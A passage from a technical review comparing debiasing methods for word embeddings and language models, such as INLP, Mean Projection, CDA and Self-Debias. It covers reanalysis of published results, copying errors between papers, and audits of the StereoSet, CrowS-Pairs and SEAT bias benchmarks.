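| Measure on GloVe | INLP, 35 rounds | Mean Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, two genders | 49.3% | 50.6% |
| Small neural network | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| Neighbour measure (0.852 before) | 0.734 | 0.745 |
| Changed neighbours, random words | 43 of 120 | 8 of 120 |
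| Changed neighbours, first names | 56 of 66 | 24 of 66 |
| SimLex-999 correlation (0.373 before) | 0.489 | 0.385 |
| WEAT, career/family (0.738 before) | 0.008 | 0.173 |
| WEAT, mathematics/arts (0.584 before) | 0.084 | 0.191 |
| WEAT, science/arts (0.467 before) | −0.310 | 0.110 |

One mean projection hid gender from a linear classifier about as well as 14 rounds of INLP did, and it disturbed the other words much less. INLP did better on SimLex-999 and on two of the three WEAT tests.

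On the biographies, Mean Projection used 28 projections, one for each profession. With BERT, its accuracy was 75.2%, its gap 0.087 and its correlation 0.395, compared with 74.7%, 0.065 and 0.353 for INLP. The results are close, with INLP slightly better on both bias measures. They don't establish how much INLP reduces accuracy, because Haghighatkhah and colleagues report 74.7% both before and after INLP, while the original study started at 80.9%. The gap of 0.001 they report for Mean Projection on word counts is also doubtful, because chance alone should produce gaps of around 0.01 or more with about 3,500 test biographies per profession.

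Mean Projection is sensitive to outliers. Suppose after the projection, four men score 1, 1, 1 and −3 along some direction, while four women all score 0. Both means are 0, but a cut-off at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight people correctly. *LEACE* (2023) proves that equal means are enough for linear guardedness, but defines guardedness by loss rather than accuracy. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose a version based on a multidimensional median, which resists outliers but takes too long to compute for vectors of this size.

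INLP's developers reached a similar conclusion about the number of directions in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. They explain that the direction that best predicts an attribute is generally not the one whose removal does most to prevent prediction. For linear regression with centred data, where the rows of X are the vectors and y holds the attribute, INLP removes the best predictor, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Removing the single direction Xᵀy, the covariance between the vectors and the attribute, would be enough.

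They then compressed BERT's biography vectors to 300 numbers each and searched for the single direction whose removal would most hurt gender prediction. Removing it lowered gender accuracy from 99.3% to 52.5% but profession accuracy only from 79.1% to 78.9%. One INLP round left gender accuracy at 99.0%, while 100 rounds lowered it to 53.2% but reduced profession accuracy to 71.9%. The TPR gap fell from 0.145 to 0.109 with the single direction removed and to 0.099 after 100 INLP rounds, so INLP narrowed the gap slightly more but lost much more profession accuracy.

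*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025), which applies INLP to models that link images and text, argues that many rounds remove sensitive attributes more completely than one because real vectors encode them along several correlated directions. That is true of directions taken from classifiers, as the 99.0% shows, but it doesn't show that a better-chosen single direction would remove less.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) also use the difference of means to correct reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They use INLP only as additional evidence about which biases are simple enough for a linear correction. The correction reduced biases related to answer length and expressions of uncertainty, but it had an inconsistent effect on the tendency to agree with the user.

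### What the later rounds remove

INLP's better SimLex-999 and WEAT scores could mean that its later rounds find subtler forms of gender bias. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this by replacing those rounds with projections along random directions, in 500 runs.

| Treatment of GloVe | SimLex-999 correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.373 |
| 35 random projections | 0.447 |
| Mean Projection, then 34 random projections | 0.478 |
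| 8 INLP rounds, then 27 random projections | 0.486 |
| 35 INLP rounds | 0.489 |

Random projections produced most of the improvement without targeting gender. In INLP, the main rise came between rounds 8 and 14, when the gender classifier was already close to chance. The loss of dimensions probably caused the improvement.

The WEAT results raise more doubt about judging debiasing by such tests. Mean Projection followed by random projections matched INLP's average score for career against family, did slightly worse for mathematics against arts, and came closer to 0 for science against arts. Random projections alone mostly raised the scores, so the initial removal of gender matters. After that, deleting arbitrary information can lower a bias score as much as further INLP rounds do.

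These random tests used word embeddings and intrinsic measures. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) made a similar comparison on BERT in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They removed grammatical information and measured how well BERT could still predict words. Its accuracy before the removal was 94.1%. Two of the three researchers had helped develop Mean Projection.

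| Information removed | INLP | Equally many random projections | Mean Projection | Equally many random projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed word classes | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad word classes | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For grammatical relations and detailed word classes, random projections did more damage than INLP. That comparison means little, because INLP used 779 and 765 projections, and removing that many random directions from BERT-base's 768-dimensional vectors leaves almost nothing. The results do show that INLP becomes very destructive when an attribute has dozens of classes. For broad word classes, INLP's 240 projections caused a 21-point drop, compared with only 4 points for 240 random ones, so INLP's later rounds don't always behave like random deletion. Mean Projection lowered the score by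 7 points with 12 projections, yet it was at least as effective as INLP at preventing a linear classifier from recovering the word classes.

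## Comparisons of the methods on the same benchmarks

The papers that introduced the four methods used different models, word lists and tests, so their results don't show which method works best. Meade and colleagues tested all four methods, and a fifth called Self-Debias, under the same conditions. Later papers often reuse their results.

Their survey covers BERT-base, GPT-2 small and two relatives of BERT (ALBERT and RoBERTa). They debiased each model separately for gender, race and religion, then measured bias with SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. To check whether debiasing harmed the models' language abilities, they used StereoSet's language modelling score, perplexity on a tenth of WikiText-2 (a set of Wikipedia articles) and GLUE's nine language-understanding tasks. They report perplexity and GLUE results only for the models debiased for gender.

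StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores depend on word probabilities, so INLP and SentDebias can affect them only by changing the hidden states from which the model predicts words. Meade and colleagues fitted both projections to the average of each sentence's hidden states. A direction that separates those averages by gender may not be the one that most affects the model's prediction of a particular word.

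### Self-Debias

Self-Debias changes neither the weights nor the hidden states. It runs the model on a text x, then runs it again with a description of unwanted behaviour in front. For gender, the description is "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender:". If the description makes a word more probable, the method lowers that word's probability in the original text:

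Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | description + x)

new p(w) ∝ α(w) · p(w | x)

Here α(w) is 1 if Δ(w) is zero or positive, and e^(λΔ(w)) if it is negative. The constant λ sets the strength.

Suppose a model fills the gap in "The nurse said that ___ was tired" with "she" at probability 0.70, "he" at 0.20 and other words at 0.10. With the description in front of the sentence, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, so Δ for "she" is 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05. At λ = 10, α for "she" is e^(−0.5) = 0.61, and after rescaling, "she" has a probability of 0.59 and "he" 0.28. The formula has no term that makes the two probabilities equal, and at λ = 50 "she" falls to 0.16 while "he" rises to 0.56.

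Self-Debias needs no word list and no training, but it runs the model twice for every prediction. It does not change the model's hidden states, so it cannot change a SEAT score or help a classifier built on the model. Meade and colleagues therefore have no SEAT or GLUE results for it.

### Results for gender

The tables give the average absolute effect size for SEAT and the stereotype scores for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The perplexity figures for BERT come from masking each token in turn, so they are not comparable with those for GPT-2.

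| BERT | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity | Language modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.620 | 60.28 | 57.25 | 4.47 | 84.17 |
| CDA | 0.722 | 59.61 | 56.11 | 4.10 | 83.08 |
| Dropout | 0.765 | 60.66 | 55.34 | 4.20 | 83.04 |
| INLP | 0.204 | 57.25 | 51.15 | 6.15 | 80.63 |
| SentDebias | 0.434 | 59.37 | 52.29 | 4.48 | 84.20 |
| Self-Debias | – | 59.34 | 52.29 | 5.49 | 84.09 |

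| GPT-2 | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity | Language modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.113 | 62.65 | 56.87 | 30.2 | 91.01 |
| CDA | 0.480 | 64.02 | 56.87 | 35.3 | 90.36 |
| Dropout | 0.476 | 63.35 | 57.63 | 37.4 | 90.40 |
| INLP | 0.119 | 60.17 | 53.44 | 42.5 | 91.62 |
| SentDebias | 0.251 | 56.05 | 56.11 | 65.5 | 87.43 |
| Self-Debias | – | 60.84 | 56.11 | 31.9 | 89.07 |

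INLP did best on all three bias tests for BERT. Four of the six SEAT associations were statistically significant before debiasing, and none were afterwards. INLP also affected first names, which are not on the survey's word list, lowering the science/arts association with names from 0.858 to −0.004. However, the two associations that had been close to 0 moved further from 0, and INLP damaged BERT's language modelling more than any other method did.

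SentDebias cut BERT's average SEAT effect size by 30%, close to the 28% in Liang and colleagues' original experiment, and barely affected its language modelling. CDA and dropout raised the SEAT effect size but lowered the CrowS-Pairs score, so whether they reduced bias depends on the test. Both also improved BERT's perplexity, which Meade and colleagues attribute to the extra training on Wikipedia. The text used to measure perplexity also comes from Wikipedia, and both methods lowered BERT's StereoSet language modelling score by about a point.

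GPT-2 showed no significant gender association on SEAT even before debiasing, although its StereoSet score was higher than BERT's. Meade and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt SEAT rather than as evidence that GPT-2 is unbiased.

SentDebias gave GPT-2 its best StereoSet score but more than doubled the model's perplexity on encyclopedia text. Removing a subspace that carried only gender should not raise perplexity that much, so the projection probably removed a good deal of other information too. The combined ICAT score, calculated from its formula, does not reflect this loss and rises from 68.0 to 76.9.

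Damaging a model's general language ability can itself lower its bias score. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) found that models with better language ability tended to have higher bias scores, with a correlation of 0.75 across 16 standard models. This may be because a model must learn a stereotype before it can rate stereotyped sentences as more likely.

### Results for race and religion

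The methods were less consistent outside gender.

| Race | BERT SEAT | BERT StereoSet | BERT CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2 SEAT | GPT-2 StereoSet | GPT-2 CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.620 | 57.03 | 62.33 | 0.448 | 58.90 | 59.69 |
| CDA | 0.569 | 56.73 | 56.70 | 0.139 | 57.31 | 60.66 |
| Dropout | 0.554 | 57.07 | 59.03 | 0.162 | 57.50 | 60.47 |
| INLP | 0.639 | 57.29 | 67.96 | 0.447 | 58.96 | 59.69 |
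| SentDebias | 0.612 | 57.78 | 62.72 | 0.421 | 56.43 | 55.43 |
| Self-Debias | – | 54.30 | 56.70 | – | 57.33 | 53.29 |

| Religion | BERT SEAT | BERT StereoSet | BERT CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2 SEAT | GPT-2 StereoSet | GPT-2 CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.492 | 59.70 | 62.86 | 0.376 | 63.26 | 62.86 |
| CDA | 0.339 | 58.37 | 60.00 | 0.138 | 63.55 | 51.43 |
| Dropout | 0.377 | 59.13 | 55.24 | 0.134 | 64.17 | 52.38 |
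| INLP | 0.460 | 60.31 | 60.95 | 0.375 | 63.95 | 61.90 |
| SentDebias | 0.439 | 58.73 | 63.81 | 0.547 | 59.62 | 35.24 |
| Self-Debias | – | 57.26 | 56.19 | – | 60.45 | 58.10 |

INLP, the most effective method for gender in BERT, made all three race scores worse, including CrowS-Pairs, which rose from 62.33 to 67.96. For gender, INLP's classifier had to tell apart sentences with male words, female words or neither. Meade and colleagues don't specify the classes for race, so it is unclear exactly what the race version removed.

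The results of SentDebias for religious bias in GPT-2 differed across the three benchmarks. The SEAT effect size rose, the StereoSet score improved, and the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 62.86 to 35.24, passing the neutral score of 50. The model had preferred the stereotype in 66 of the 105 pairs and now did so in 37, which is slightly further from an even split. In ALBERT, SentDebias lowered the CrowS-Pairs score for religion from 60.00 to 25.71.

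The survey's scoring rule may explain part of these swings, because it is sensitive to how probable each group word is in general. If a projection made "Muslim" less probable in every context, the score could fall without any change in what the model associates with Muslims.

Small test sets add to the uncertainty. A model that chose at random would have a standard error of √(50 × 50/105) = 4.9 points on the 105 religion pairs, so it would usually score between 40 and 60. On the 262 gender pairs, the range would be 44 to 56. BERT's original gender score of 57.25 is just outside that range. Comparisons between versions of one model are somewhat more precise, because all versions are tested on the same pairs, but differences of a point or two mean little.

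The table counts how many results moved closer to 50 after debiasing. Each type of bias has eight results, one for each of the four models on StereoSet and on CrowS-Pairs.

| Method | Gender (of 8) | Race (of 8) | Religion (of 8) | Total (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Dropout | 5 | 6 | 7 | 18 |
| INLP | 7 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| SentDebias | 7 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Self-Debias | 6 | 8 | 8 | 22 |

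The two projection methods, INLP and SentDebias, did better on gender than the retraining methods, CDA and dropout, but worse on race and religion. However, the totals for CDA and dropout overstate their success, because each includes six improvements in ALBERT, whose language modelling score fell by 10 to 14 points.

Meade and colleagues conclude that Self-Debias is the strongest method, and the number of scores it improved supports this. It is also the only method that acts directly on word probabilities, which both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure. Its two failures were on gender bias in ALBERT, where the StereoSet score rose from 59.93 to 61.52 and the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 48.09 to 45.04.

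The advantage may not carry over to larger models. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the survey's implementation of Self-Debias on two models with seven to eight billion parameters. The StereoSet stereotype score fell from 65.2 to 54.5 in Mistral-7B and from 67.7 to 57.5 in Llama3-8B. But their language modelling scores fell by 33 and 36 points, to just under 60; choosing at random would give 50.

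### Unequal settings

The survey used the same data and tests for every method, but it put CDA and dropout at a disadvantage by training them for only 2,000 steps, with 512 text sequences per step. Webster and colleagues had used 100,000 steps for dropout and a million for a CDA model trained from scratch. The survey's weak results for the two methods in BERT may therefore be due to too little training.

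INLP changed GPT-2's average SEAT scores by no more than 0.006 for any of the three biases. But Meade and colleagues trained only 10 classifiers for GPT-2, compared with 80 for BERT, because larger numbers were unstable on GPT-2. With three gender classes, each classifier can remove up to three dimensions, so INLP could remove up to 240 of BERT's 768 dimensions but only 30 of GPT-2's. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether INLP works poorly on GPT-2 or whether ten classifiers were too few.

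For BERT, the survey used the dropout rates that Webster and colleagues had reported as best for BERT Large on different tests. Tuning the settings for the survey's own models might have changed the ranking.

### How much the Wikipedia training did

CDA and dropout should work in quite different ways, but in GPT-2 they had almost the same effect on every SEAT gender test.

| SEAT test | GPT-2, untreated | CDA | Dropout |
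|---|---|---|---|
| Career/family, names | 0.138 | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| Career/family, gender words | 0.003 | −0.034 | −0.040 |
| Mathematics/arts, names | 0.002 | 0.874 | 0.873 |
| Mathematics/arts, gender words | −0.023 | 0.898 | 0.866 |
| Science/arts, names | −0.287 | 0.396 | 0.384 |
| Science/arts, gender words | −0.224 | 0.516 | 0.527 |

The two columns never differ by more than 0.032, while both differ from the untreated model by up to 0.92. On religion, the averages were 0.138 and 0.134, down from 0.376 for the untreated model. The obvious common cause is the 2,000 training steps on Wikipedia. Radford and colleagues had left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's original training text, so this kind of writing was new to the model.

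The survey doesn't include a run with the Wikipedia training alone, which would separate the effect of that training from the effect of the debiasing. The dropout run is close to one, because Meade and colleagues raised GPT-2's dropout rate only from the usual 0.10 to 0.15.

They also repeated the CDA and dropout training with three random seeds and evaluated each resulting model on StereoSet. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the stereotype scores for three of the models.

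| Model and bias | Untreated | CDA | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 60.28 | 59.45 ± 0.16 | 60.27 ± 0.55 |
| BERT, race | 57.03 | 56.72 ± 0.02 | 56.96 ± 0.21 |
| BERT, religion | 59.70 | 58.52 ± 0.13 | 59.72 ± 0.59 |
| RoBERTa, gender | 66.32 | 63.99 ± 0.41 | 66.24 ± 0.08 |
| RoBERTa, race | 61.67 | 60.94 ± 0.24 | 60.49 ± 0.35 |
| RoBERTa, religion | 64.28 | 63.83 ± 0.62 | 62.53 ± 1.26 |
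| GPT-2, gender | 62.65 | 64.02 ± 0.26 | 63.06 ± 0.26 |
| GPT-2, race | 58.90 | 57.51 ± 0.17 | 57.49 ± 0.13 |
| GPT-2, religion | 63.26 | 64.12 ± 0.50 | 64.28 ± 0.18 |

Dropout had no effect on BERT's average scores. The improvement on religion in the survey's main results, from 59.70 to 59.13, disappears when scores are averaged over three seeds. If the dropout runs are treated as plain extra training, the difference between the scores for counterfactual data augmentation and dropout roughly measures the effect of swapping words. By this measure, swapping lowered the gender score by 0.8 points in BERT and 2.3 in RoBERTa but raised it by 1.0 in GPT-2. GPT-2's race score improved equally with either method, so swapping probably contributed nothing to that improvement.

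CDA for gender, race and religion should produce three different models, but in GPT-2 all three have the same language modelling score, 90.36, and the same average over seeds. In BERT, the scores differ slightly. This makes the GPT-2 results harder to interpret, because Meade and colleagues may have used one set of CDA models for all three biases. If so, at least some of GPT-2's CDA scores come from models trained on text in which words were swapped for a different bias.

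### A control for CDA, in smaller models

Trhlik and colleagues ran the missing kind of control, but on BabyLMs, which are models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by age 13. The model that needs the least compute takes about 30 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with over 500 for BERT.

The models in this experiment were trained from scratch with two-sided CDA for gender, whose swapped copies made the corpus 59% longer. The control corpus instead contained duplicates of an equal number of randomly chosen sentences. Training on the control corpus lowered measured bias only slightly, while CDA clearly lowered it, and four CDA runs with different seeds gave similar results. Swapping therefore reduces measured bias more than duplication alone when a model is trained on swapped text from the start. The experiment doesn't show that 2,000 further steps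 are enough to change an already trained model.

Trhlik and colleagues also applied the four methods to BERT and two trained BabyLMs, largely following the survey's setup. They measured bias as the average of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores. SentDebias and gender INLP reduced bias in all three models. CDA did too, more for gender than for race, and dropout had a weaker effect. Race INLP again did not reduce bias, and it also harmed language ability, which they measured with tests of grammar and basic world knowledge.

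This result agrees with the survey's finding that INLP is weak at reducing racial bias, though the two studies share much of their method and use the same two bias tests. Averaging the two test scores can also hide disagreements between them. A model that scored 58 on StereoSet and 42 on CrowS-Pairs would average 50 and appear perfectly neutral.

Gender INLP improved the language ability of the BabyLM trained for 1,500 passes over its text, harmed that of the BabyLM trained for 20 passes, and made little difference to BERT's. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the first model was overfitted and benefited from losing some detail. A projection's effect on language ability may therefore depend on how the model was trained as well as on what the projection removes.

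### Figures copied from one paper to another

Later papers often compare a new method with older ones by reusing published scores. The comparison is valid only if the scores come from the same model and scoring rule and were copied correctly.

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, introduce a method called HEIMAT. It builds sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, then trains the model to make the same predictions for each. If p_1 to p_n are the predictions for n such prompts and m is their average, the training loss is

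(1/n) Σ KL(p_i ‖ m)

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The loss is 0 when all the predictions agree. HEIMAT brought BERT's CrowS-Pairs score to exactly 50.00 for gender and 47.48 for race.

Lan and colleagues write that they ran the older methods with default settings, but most of those methods' CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores for BERT match the survey's to two decimal places. The scores that don't match change what the table appears to show.

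| Stereotype score | Survey | HEIMAT paper |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, race, CrowS-Pairs: untreated | 62.33 | 58.12 |
| BERT, race, CrowS-Pairs: dropout | 59.03 | 59.03 |
| BERT, gender, StereoSet: untreated | 60.28 | 60.28 |
| BERT, gender, StereoSet: INLP | 57.25 | 67.25 |
| GPT-2, gender, StereoSet: untreated | 62.65 | 65.58 |
| GPT-2, gender, StereoSet: CDA | 64.02 | 64.02 |

The survey and the HEIMAT paper both report a race score of 59.03 for BERT with dropout. This is an improvement in the survey but looks like a deterioration in the HEIMAT paper, which lists a lower score for untreated BERT. The HEIMAT paper's scores for untreated BERT match those that Nangia and colleagues published under their original scoring rule, while its scores for the debiased versions match the survey, which uses a different rule. The HEIMAT paper also gives INLP a StereoSet gender score of 67.25, probably a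 misprint for 57.25, which makes INLP look like the worst of the four methods on that measure instead of the best.

Lan and colleagues' GPT-2 comparison appears to mix model sizes. They say they used GPT-2 medium, and their StereoSet gender score for the untreated model matches the one the bias-unlearning paper reports for GPT-2 medium. But their CDA score matches the survey's figure for GPT-2 small. CDA therefore appears to lower GPT-2's gender score in their comparison, although it raised the score in the survey.

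These errors don't affect HEIMAT's own scores, but those also need careful interpretation, because whether a result is close to 50 depends partly on when training stops. BERT's overall CrowS-Pairs score for race and gender was 57.63 after training with 5,000 prompts and 51.86 with 20,000, and it was still falling. The score for TinyBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fell from 58.16 to 46.22.

The Context-CDA paper by Parihar and colleagues has a similar problem. It swaps the survey's GPT-2 results for SentDebias and Self-Debias. In the survey, SentDebias has a StereoSet score of 56.05 and a language modelling score of 87.43, while Self-Debias has 60.84 and 89.07. The swap makes Self-Debias appear to have given GPT-2 the best stereotype score of all the methods listed, when that result belongs to SentDebias. The two methods' language modelling scores for BERT are also swapped, though they differ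 by only 0.11.

The same paper reports a nearly ideal StereoSet stereotype score of 49.16 for BERT with INLP. However, the language modelling score was 50.25, so the model could hardly distinguish meaningful text from meaningless text. In the survey, BERT with INLP had a stereotype score of 57.25 and a language modelling score of 80.63.

The same method name can also refer to different procedures. In the paper on bias unlearning, "CDA" means training on the anti-stereotypical answers from one part of StereoSet and testing on another. This lowered GPT-2 Large's overall StereoSet score from 64.3 to 52.6. On CrowS-Pairs, the model's religion score stayed at 71.43 and its gender score rose slightly, from 59.16 to 59.94. The model had learned the kind of answer that improves its StereoSet score, but little of that carried over to CrowS-Pairs.

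### What GLUE averages hide

Meade and colleagues found that debiasing made little difference to GLUE scores after fine-tuning. GPT-2's average was 73.0 before debiasing and between 72.6 and 74.2 afterwards. Judging by BERT's average, dropout and INLP seem to do some damage, but its scores on the individual tasks suggest otherwise.

| BERT | All nine tasks | Without WNLI | CoLA only |
|---|---|---|---|
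| Untreated | 77.7 | 82.0 | 55.9 |
| CDA | 77.5 | 82.5 | 55.9 |
| Dropout | 76.3 | 81.2 | 49.8 |
| INLP | 76.8 | 82.2 | 56.1 |
| SentDebias | 77.8 | 82.0 | 56.4 |

INLP's lower average comes entirely from WNLI, a test of pronoun understanding with only 71 items. Always giving the more common answer would score 56%, and every BERT version in the survey scored below 45%, so the differences between their WNLI scores are not meaningful. Without WNLI, INLP slightly improved BERT's average.

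Dropout hurts performance mainly on CoLA, the grammar task. BERT and RoBERTa each lost about six points on it, and ALBERT fell from 55.5 to 12.4. Lan and colleagues also report a loss of about six points for BERT. When Kaneko and colleagues raised the dropout rate during fine-tuning instead of before it, the CoLA score hardly changed.

Fine-tuning may also hide what a method removed. Liang and colleagues found that SentDebias lowered BERT's CoLA score by 2.2 points when they trained only a linear classifier on the debiased vectors. In the survey, where the whole network was fine-tuned, the score rose by half a point. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helps a model relearn what it needs for a task. It could relearn information about gender in the same way, so a good GLUE score doesn't show that a method removed only what it was meant to.

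GLUE averages are also weak for this purpose because few of the test items involve gender, so worse performance on those items may barely change the average. Kaneko and colleagues counted words in the nine tasks and found that, in CoLA, only 174 of 1,043 items contain a female word and only 96 contain an occupation. They applied CDA while fine-tuning BERT and measured the change in performance separately for each kind of item.

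| Task | Change on all items | Change on items with female words |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammar) | −1.36 | −3.42 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | −1.01 | −1.95 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | −0.11 | −0.81 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | −0.21 | −0.69 |

CDA reduced performance more on items with female words than on the full set in all nine tasks. Kaneko and colleagues then varied the share of training examples with swapped gender words from none to all in the three largest tasks. As the share rose, the drop in performance on gendered and occupational items grew steadily, while the overall drop fluctuated in two of the three tasks. They attribute the harm to swaps that produce false sentences, such as "He gets pregnant".

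With only 174 items, a two-point difference on CoLA could easily be chance, but chance is less likely to produce differences in the same direction on nine tasks. Some of the smaller subsets look unreliable. Only six WNLI items mention an occupation, so each is worth almost 17 points. A single run therefore could not produce the 2.71-point loss the paper reports on them. The paper also counts male words in all 71 WNLI items, perhaps because the program found "he" inside words such as "the". The experiment applied CDA during fine-tuning, so the losses may be smaller when developers use it in continued pretraining, as the survey did.

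## Audits of the benchmarks themselves

A better stereotype score is evidence of debiasing only if the test measures stereotypes and nothing else changed the score. Several research teams have checked this by inspecting the test items, adding control groups and retraining one model with different random seeds.

### How much of an improvement could be damage

Since random choices score a perfect 50 on StereoSet, damage to a model can pass for debiasing. StereoSet's language modelling score allows a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose a method makes the model answer at random on a share q of the items and changes nothing else. Random answers give 50 on both scores, so each score moves towards 50 by the same proportion:

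new score = 50 + (1 − q)(old score − 50)

In the survey by Meade and colleagues, INLP lowered BERT's language modelling score from 84.17 to 80.63. The same fall would occur if the model answered a tenth of the items at random (q = 3.54/34.17 = 0.10). Those random answers would also lower the gender stereotype score by 1.1 points, about a third of its actual fall. The table repeats the calculation for three other gender-debiased models.

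| Model and method | Actual fall in stereotype score | Fall expected from damage alone |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, INLP | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2, SentDebias | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| ALBERT, CDA | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| ALBERT, dropout | 1.5 | 3.2 |

Damage to the model could account for most of CDA's apparent success in ALBERT and all of dropout's, but it explains less in the other two models. These estimates may be too low, because telling "soft" from "fish" is easier than choosing between "soft" and "determined", so a damaged model may lose the finer preference first.

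### Faults in the test items

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) listed faults that a test item can have, then checked 100 random pairs from each dataset for them.

| Dataset | Total pairs | No faults | No faults beyond basic ones, such as typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, fill-in-the-blank | 2,106 | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, follow-up sentences | 2,123 | 0% | 9% |
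| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 3% | 7% |

These percentages depend on a strict standard, which rules out a pair for a single fault of any kind. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý, 2023) also cites an estimate by Nangia and colleagues that 38% of StereoSet items have problems.

The title of the audit by Blodgett and colleagues comes from a StereoSet item that begins "I really like Norweigan [sic] salmon". The model must then choose between continuations about an exchange student who shines in art shows and one who shines at football. StereoSet categorizes this item under race. One CrowS-Pairs item compares a Scottish racehorse with an American one.

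Faults like these mostly add noise, but others push the score in one direction. CrowS-Pairs compares "Vince was poor so he had very little money" with a version in which Vince is rich. Any competent language model will rate the "poor" version as more likely, and the test will count that as a stereotype, so a model may get a better score if its language modeling gets worse.

CrowS-Pairs also often compares groups of different kinds. Blodgett and colleagues found 18 pairs that replace "poor" with "white" and one that replaces Mexicans with Christians.

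StereoSet has a problem that better proofreading would not solve. In one item, the model chooses between "caring" and "mean" to describe a mother. The harmful stereotype is that mothers are more caring than fathers, but the item never mentions fathers. A model that prefers "caring" for mothers may prefer it just as strongly for fathers.

### Adding the missing control group

Pikuliak and colleagues added the missing comparison by swapping the group in each StereoSet item while keeping the same two options. Suppose a model gives "weak" a probability of 0.04 and "strong" 0.01 after "Women are", but 0.05 and 0.01 after "Men are". StereoSet would count the first result as a stereotype about women, even though the model associates weakness slightly more with men.

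Pikuliak and colleagues tested RoBERTa on StereoSet's public development set. They measured the model's preference on each item as the difference between the log-probabilities of the two options.

| StereoSet items | Stereotype score, original group | Stereotype score, control group | Correlation between preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 71 | 64 | 0.95 |
| Gender, unsuitable items removed | 68 | 60 | 0.96 |
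| Race | 61 | 58 | 0.92 |

On 39% of the gender items that counted as stereotypical, the model preferred the same word even more strongly when the sentence was about the other gender. This is partly because stereotypical words tend to be more common. The model's preferences on gender items correlated at 0.41 with the relative frequency of the two words in Google Books.

These results weaken the case for 50 as the target score. If a method made RoBERTa treat women and men alike, the two gender scores would be equal, but they would probably still be in the sixties. To reach 50, the method would also have to change preferences that have nothing to do with gender.

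Pikuliak and colleagues tested CrowS-Pairs by keeping both groups in each pair and negating the claim, so that "Women are weak" and "Men are weak" became "Women aren't weak" and "Men aren't weak". A model that follows the stereotype should switch its preference, but the correlation between the original and negated pairs was 0.87. Models of this size handle negation badly, which may explain part of the result. When they replaced a key word instead, such as changing "can't drive" to "can't cook", the correlation was still 0.76.

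The tests do contain some information about bias. Scores for the original groups were consistently higher than those for the control groups, so Pikuliak and colleagues propose measuring the difference:

f = preference for the stereotypical word with the original group − the same preference with the control group

The average f was above 0 for gender, race and profession, which suggests that RoBERTa associates stereotypes in these categories with particular groups. But f and the original StereoSet score agreed on the direction of bias in only 54% to 62% of English items, little better than chance.

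### The same model with a different random seed

In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) trained BERT-base from scratch five times on the same text with the same settings. Only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the order of the examples, differed between runs. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the stereotype scores.

| Items | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
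|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.2 ± 2.5 | 59.1 ± 0.7 |
| Race | 54.4 ± 4.7 | 54.8 ± 1.1 |
| Religion | 68.9 ± 8.0 | 51.8 ± 2.8 |
| All | 57.1 ± 2.8 | 57.4 ± 0.7 |

The two tests also give different results for religion, where CrowS-Pairs shows a strong bias and StereoSet almost none. SEAT effect sizes were unstable too, often changing sign from one seed to the next. Yet after fine-tuning, the five models performed nearly equally on ordinary tasks. On film reviews, for example, their accuracy was 91.2% ± 0.3.

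This variation limits how far the result of a before-and-after comparison generalises, though it doesn't directly affect the comparison itself when it starts from one released model, as in the survey. If INLP lowers the CrowS-Pairs gender score of one BERT by six points, it might lower the score of a BERT trained with another seed by more or less. Aribandi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to restrict their conclusions to the model they tested.

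### How often the tests agree

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) compared bias measures for pretrained language models and found many of them incompatible. Results depended heavily on the template sentences, the word lists and the choice of vector. For example, the original version of SEAT uses BERT's vector for the marker at the start of the sentence, while later versions use the vector of the tested word or vectors from the first four layers. Delobelle and colleagues recommend avoiding vector-based measures and testing fairness on real tasks instead.

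The survey reports SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores for four debiasing methods, two main models and three biases, a total of 24 cases. All three tests agree on whether bias rose or fell in only eight cases, of which six are improvements and two are deteriorations. If each result were a coin toss, all three would agree in six cases on average. Some of the changes are tiny, so part of the disagreement is noise, but two researchers who each used a different one of these tests could easily reach different conclusions.

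### Replacing the instructions with nonsense

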